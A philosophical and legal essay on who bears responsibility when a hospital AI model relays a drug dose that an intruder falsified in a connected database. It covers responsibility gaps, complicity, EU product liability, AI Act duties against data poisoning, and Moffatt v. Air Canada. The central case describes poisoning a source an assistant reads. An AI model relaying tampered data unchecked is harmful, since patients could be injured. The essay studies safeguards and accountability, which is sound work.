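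| Keeper of the record | That somebody would try to alter records, though not which ones | Limits on who can edit, and a second person's approval for any change to a maximum dose |
| Developer | That customers would connect the assistant to sources an attacker can reach | A display of when the record last changed, and a further query when a figure looks odd |
| Hospital | That nurses would act on answers without seeing the record | An independent drug guide, and a rule that a pharmacist confirms unusual doses |
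| Nurse | That a single source can be wrong and an overdose can kill | A look at the packaging or a call to the pharmacy |

The intruder may not have had this patient in mind, but anyone who multiplies a maximum dose by ten can foresee that a patient might be harmed. The developer had no way to know that the 400 mg figure was false, but it could have known that assistants accept good forgeries as genuine, at least after Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues published tests in which nine models did so.

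The nurse may have had a clue that the assistant lacked. If the tablets contain 20 mg each, she had to count out twenty of them. Counting out that many should make most nurses stop, even if they reasonably believed the figure when they read it. We can therefore judge her belief and her action differently.

Any one of these checks might have saved the patient, so each party can truthfully say that somebody else could have prevented the harm. This is a poor defence, because one party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. The intruder's malice and the keeper's carelessness are separate faults, and neither lessens the other.

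### Can a machine's error be nobody's fault?

Some philosophers think that machines can cause harm for which no person is responsible. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that a person is responsible for something only if she knows the relevant facts and can choose what to do in light of them. The manual for an ordinary machine describes how it will behave, so an operator who follows the manual takes over both control and responsibility. If the machine behaves in some other way, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle exploded, the manufacturer is responsible.

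Matthias argues that machines that learn while in use upset this arrangement:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. A machine that changes its own rules in use will do things that neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control.
3. So nobody is responsible for those things.

Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, and thinks it unrealistic to avoid it by giving up such machines.

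The hospital's assistant has fixed parameters and doesn't learn in use, so the argument doesn't apply to it directly. But one of Matthias's examples resembles its case. A vehicle on Mars stores pictures of the ground it crosses and estimates of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The programmer can say that the program was correct and that the vehicle relied on facts it had collected after landing. The assistant's developer can likewise say that the false figure entered the database after delivery.

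However, someone other than the developer may still have had control. Matthias contrasts neural networks, whose stored information nobody can read directly, with older systems that store facts as explicit symbols, which people can inspect and correct at any time. A drug record is an explicit symbol, so the keeper could have compared the database with the previous day's copy each morning and looked into every difference.

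Nobody could have predicted that an intruder would alter this record on this night, but the keeper could predict that somebody would eventually try something similar. Matthias gives such general knowledge little weight, remarking that a statistic about how well most lifts perform is no guarantee against a particular error. That standard seems too strict, because a bank that leaves its vault open is careless even if it doesn't know when robbers will come.

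If a general forecast is enough to make people responsible for taking precautions, a responsibility gap can exist only where everyone took reasonable ones. Even then, the problem may not be specific to machines. Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault and that society shares their cost, for example through insurance. Löhr reports in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that critics such as Tigard regard the standard examples of responsibility gaps as accidents of this sort. The dosage case isn't an accident, because the intruder altered the record on purpose.

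### Who owes the nurse an explanation?

Löhr argues that chatbots create a different gap, which remains even if the critics are right about cars and lifts. Suppose, to take Löhr's example, I tell you that your bank opens on Sundays. I then owe *you* a true statement and a good reason for making it. You can demand an apology or an excuse from me, whereas a stranger normally can't. When a chatbot makes a false statement, its user may have nobody suitable to demand one from.

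One proposal is that the chatbot's owners answer for its errors by proxy. Löhr attributes versions of it to Nickel, to Green and Michel, and to Butlin and Viebahn. Nickel considers it absurd to hold a computer accountable for a promise or an assertion, and thinks ultimate responsibility lies with people or companies, or with nobody.

Löhr accepts this for simple transactions. If you order chocolate through a voice assistant and receive socks, the shop owes you an apology. But Löhr imagines a future home assistant that takes a year to adapt to its owner and comes with a warning that it will make mistakes at first. You ask it to turn on the oven at six and come home to cold food. The company sold you a device that has to make mistakes to learn, so the device isn't defective. The company can't predict its particular errors or find out why this one happened. Löhr concludes that the company doesn't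 owe you an apology for the cold food, although it would be liable if the assistant never improved.

We must then either broaden our notion of responsibility so that the chatbot itself can be responsible for what it says, or conclude that it hasn't really said anything and that we have no language for what it did. Löhr finds the first option more attractive.

The argument is weaker for the hospital's assistant. It isn't learning from its mistakes, the hospital put it on the wards for nurses to rely on, and the logs may show exactly where the figure came from. If they do, the hospital can truthfully explain to the nurse why the answer was false, which is much of what she would want from a human speaker.

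The hospital can do this even if it didn't assert the sentence on her screen. A newspaper prints a correction when a printing fault changes a number, although no journalist wrote the false one. So even if the assistant asserted nothing, as the second option says, somebody can still answer for the text. We can also call the text wrong, just as people call a clock wrong without supposing that it broke a commitment.

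### Answering for what someone else did

A person can also share responsibility for another person's failing. In an example from *Epistemic Complicity* (Boult, 2024), Jim's ten-year-old son forgets to secure the lid of the rubbish bin, and raccoons make a mess of the neighbour's yard. The neighbour may fairly hold Jim accountable, though not in quite the same way as if Jim had forgotten the lid himself. Boult calls this *vicarious* responsibility and argues that people can also bear it for others' failings of belief and inquiry.

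If the assistant is exempt, the hospital would be directly responsible for how it chose, connected and supervised a tool, as Jim is when he forgets the lid himself. It would not be vicariously responsible, as Jim is for his son, because vicarious responsibility concerns another agent's conduct, and an exempt assistant's conduct isn't a wrong in which the hospital could share.

Boult's account is more useful for the relationship between the careless people and the intruder. One way to be vicariously responsible is to be *complicit*. On this account, someone is complicit in another's epistemic wrong or harm only if:

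- she contributes to it voluntarily, or at least not by accident;
- she knows that she is contributing, or is culpably ignorant of it;
- she knows that what she contributes to is epistemically wrong or harmful, or is culpably ignorant of it.

Boult adapts these conditions from work on moral complicity by Lepora and Goodin. In one of their cases, a man wants sleeping pills to keep his husband asleep while he goes out with a lover. A doctor who knows the plan and prescribes the pills for the fee is complicit, even though he doesn't share the man's aim. The doctor wouldn't be complicit if he reasonably believed that the pills were for the man himself.

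In the dosage case, the main wrong is the intruder's deception of the hospital's staff. A keeper who had been warned that anyone who could log in could change a dose, and who did nothing, meets all three conditions, because on Boult's account failing to act can count as a contribution. A keeper who followed good practice, but whose system had an undiscovered flaw that the intruder exploited, doesn't meet them all, because that ignorance wasn't culpable. Nor does a nurse who innocently repeats the figure to a colleague. Complicity requires all three conditions, but meeting them doesn't prove it.

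It is less clear that the careless keeper deserves *epistemic* blame. Boult's main example is a newscaster who knowingly encourages bad reasoning in his audience for profit. He believes little of what he says, but he shares the blame for his viewers' culpable beliefs. The nurse's belief wasn't culpable, and the intruder's deception looks like a moral wrong that happened to produce a false belief. The keeper seems to share responsibility for that wrong, but moral complicity alone could explain this.

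### Product liability in December 2026

Courts have to decide who pays even when philosophers disagree about who is to blame. Under *strict liability*, a claimant doesn't need to prove that anyone was careless. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies this rule to software, including AI systems. An injured patient still has to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between them.

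The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrects the directive's start date, so that the new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An assistant supplied by then stays under the 1985 directive, which left unclear what counts as a product. A large enough later update could make the assistant a new product and bring it under the new rules.

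Member states also have to write the directive into national law by 9 December. The law firm Matheson's briefing *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), dated 4 December, reports that Ireland had promised to meet the deadline but had not yet published a draft.

Under the new rules, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A false answer doesn't prove a defect, but a security weakness can be one, for example when the product fails to meet safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. If a defect and a third party's act both contribute to the damage, the third party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The directive gives the example of someone who exploits a security weakness.

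If the intruder got in through a security flaw that made the assistant less safe than the public may expect, the developer would owe the patient full compensation, even though the intruder committed the crime. If he instead guessed the password to the separate drug database, and the assistant was as safe as the public may expect, the assistant would not be defective and the developer would owe nothing under the directive.

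The false figure is harder to classify. The European Union's directive does not count information, such as the contents of digital files, as a product. But it treats a digital service as part of a product if the product needs the service for one of its functions and the manufacturer supplies the service or agrees to its connection. The supply of traffic data to a navigation system is an example. A drug-data service sold with the assistant might qualify, but a database that the hospital connected without the manufacturer's agreement probably wouldn't. Courts will have to decide whether a wrong number in such a service is a defective component or merely false information.

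Several defences that might excuse a person give a manufacturer little protection. A manufacturer can escape liability if the most advanced knowledge available couldn't have revealed the defect, but its own ignorance isn't enough. Warning users that the assistant makes mistakes doesn't make a defective assistant safe. A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, but the patient only took what she was given. If the nurse carelessly failed to check the dose, that would presumably count as an omission by another third party, which doesn't change the manufacturer's liability.

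Claims that the hospital was careless in using the assistant fall under national law, which varies, rather than the directive. According to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, Italy has since 30 September 2026 given people harmed by AI systems easier access to evidence and a rebuttable presumption of causation. The EU had planned common rules of this sort in an AI Liability Directive but withdrew the proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that EU lawmakers are split over whether to bring such rules back. In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI systems as products, but The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that nothing has changed yet and that the commission expects to report in late 2027.

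### The duty to resist manipulation

The EU's AI Act regulates how developers build systems, but not who compensates an injured person. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning (attacks on training data) and inputs designed to make a model err.

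A forged drug record doesn't fit this list well, because it isn't training data and the assistant reads it correctly. The general duty to resist outsiders fits better, but only if the open database counts as a weakness of the AI system and not just of the hospital's other equipment.

Mondaq reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 15, to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Nobody therefore has to comply with Article 15 in December 2026. The later date applies to the assistant if it counts as a medical device that needs outside certification, and Article 15 will never apply to it if it isn't high-risk.

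### An airline and its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, had read in the chatbot's reply that customers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Another page of the airline's website correctly stated that they couldn't. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

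The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a company's website against another. The same reasoning might help a nurse who relied on the tool her hospital gave her, though a professional who gives drugs probably has to check more than a customer does.

The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case involved no corrupted input. The airline had published the correct rule on its website, and its chatbot contradicted it. If an intruder had falsified the rule and the chatbot had accurately repeated the false version, the tribunal would have needed to ask how well the airline protected its website.

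### Liability and justification

The airline lost on *negligence*, which requires a failure to take reasonable care. An American judge, Learned Hand, expressed the idea as a formula in 1947. A person is careless if she omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability P of the harm multiplied by its size L, or

B < P × L.

Suppose tighter limits on who can edit the drug database would cost 20,000 euros a year and cut the yearly chance of a fatal forgery from 1% to 0.1%. If we value the harm at 5 million euros, the limits save an expected 0.009 × 5,000,000 = 45,000 euros a year. By this test, the keeper is careless not to introduce them. Courts rarely calculate like this, but they do consider how likely and serious a harm was, and how hard it would have been to prevent.

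None of these quantities concerns how well the assistant reasoned. The table gives the likely legal results for four variations on the dosage case, assuming the new directive applies.

| What happened | Was anyone apart from the intruder negligent? | Is the assistant's developer strictly liable? | What supports the assistant's answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intruder defeats excellent security at the database | No | No | A record showing 400 mg |
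| The keeper lets anyone with a login edit records | Yes, the keeper | No, if the assistant itself is safe | A record showing 400 mg |
| A discoverable flaw in the assistant, missed despite careful testing, lets the intruder swap the figure | No | Yes | A record showing 400 mg |
| The assistant makes up a dose of 40 mg, which happens to be right | Perhaps, but nobody is harmed | No, because nobody is harmed | Nothing |

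In the first three rows, the assistant can receive the same text and give the same answer, but the legal result changes. If justification depends only on the context and the parameters, the three answers are equally justified. In the last row, the answer has no support, but nobody can claim compensation for it.

A court decides whether the keeper of a database took enough care, not how many of the records are true. A careless keeper may, by luck, have far fewer false records than a careful one whose errors nobody has found. A reliabilist might still find the court's verdict more informative, because a badly guarded database may be a less reliable source.
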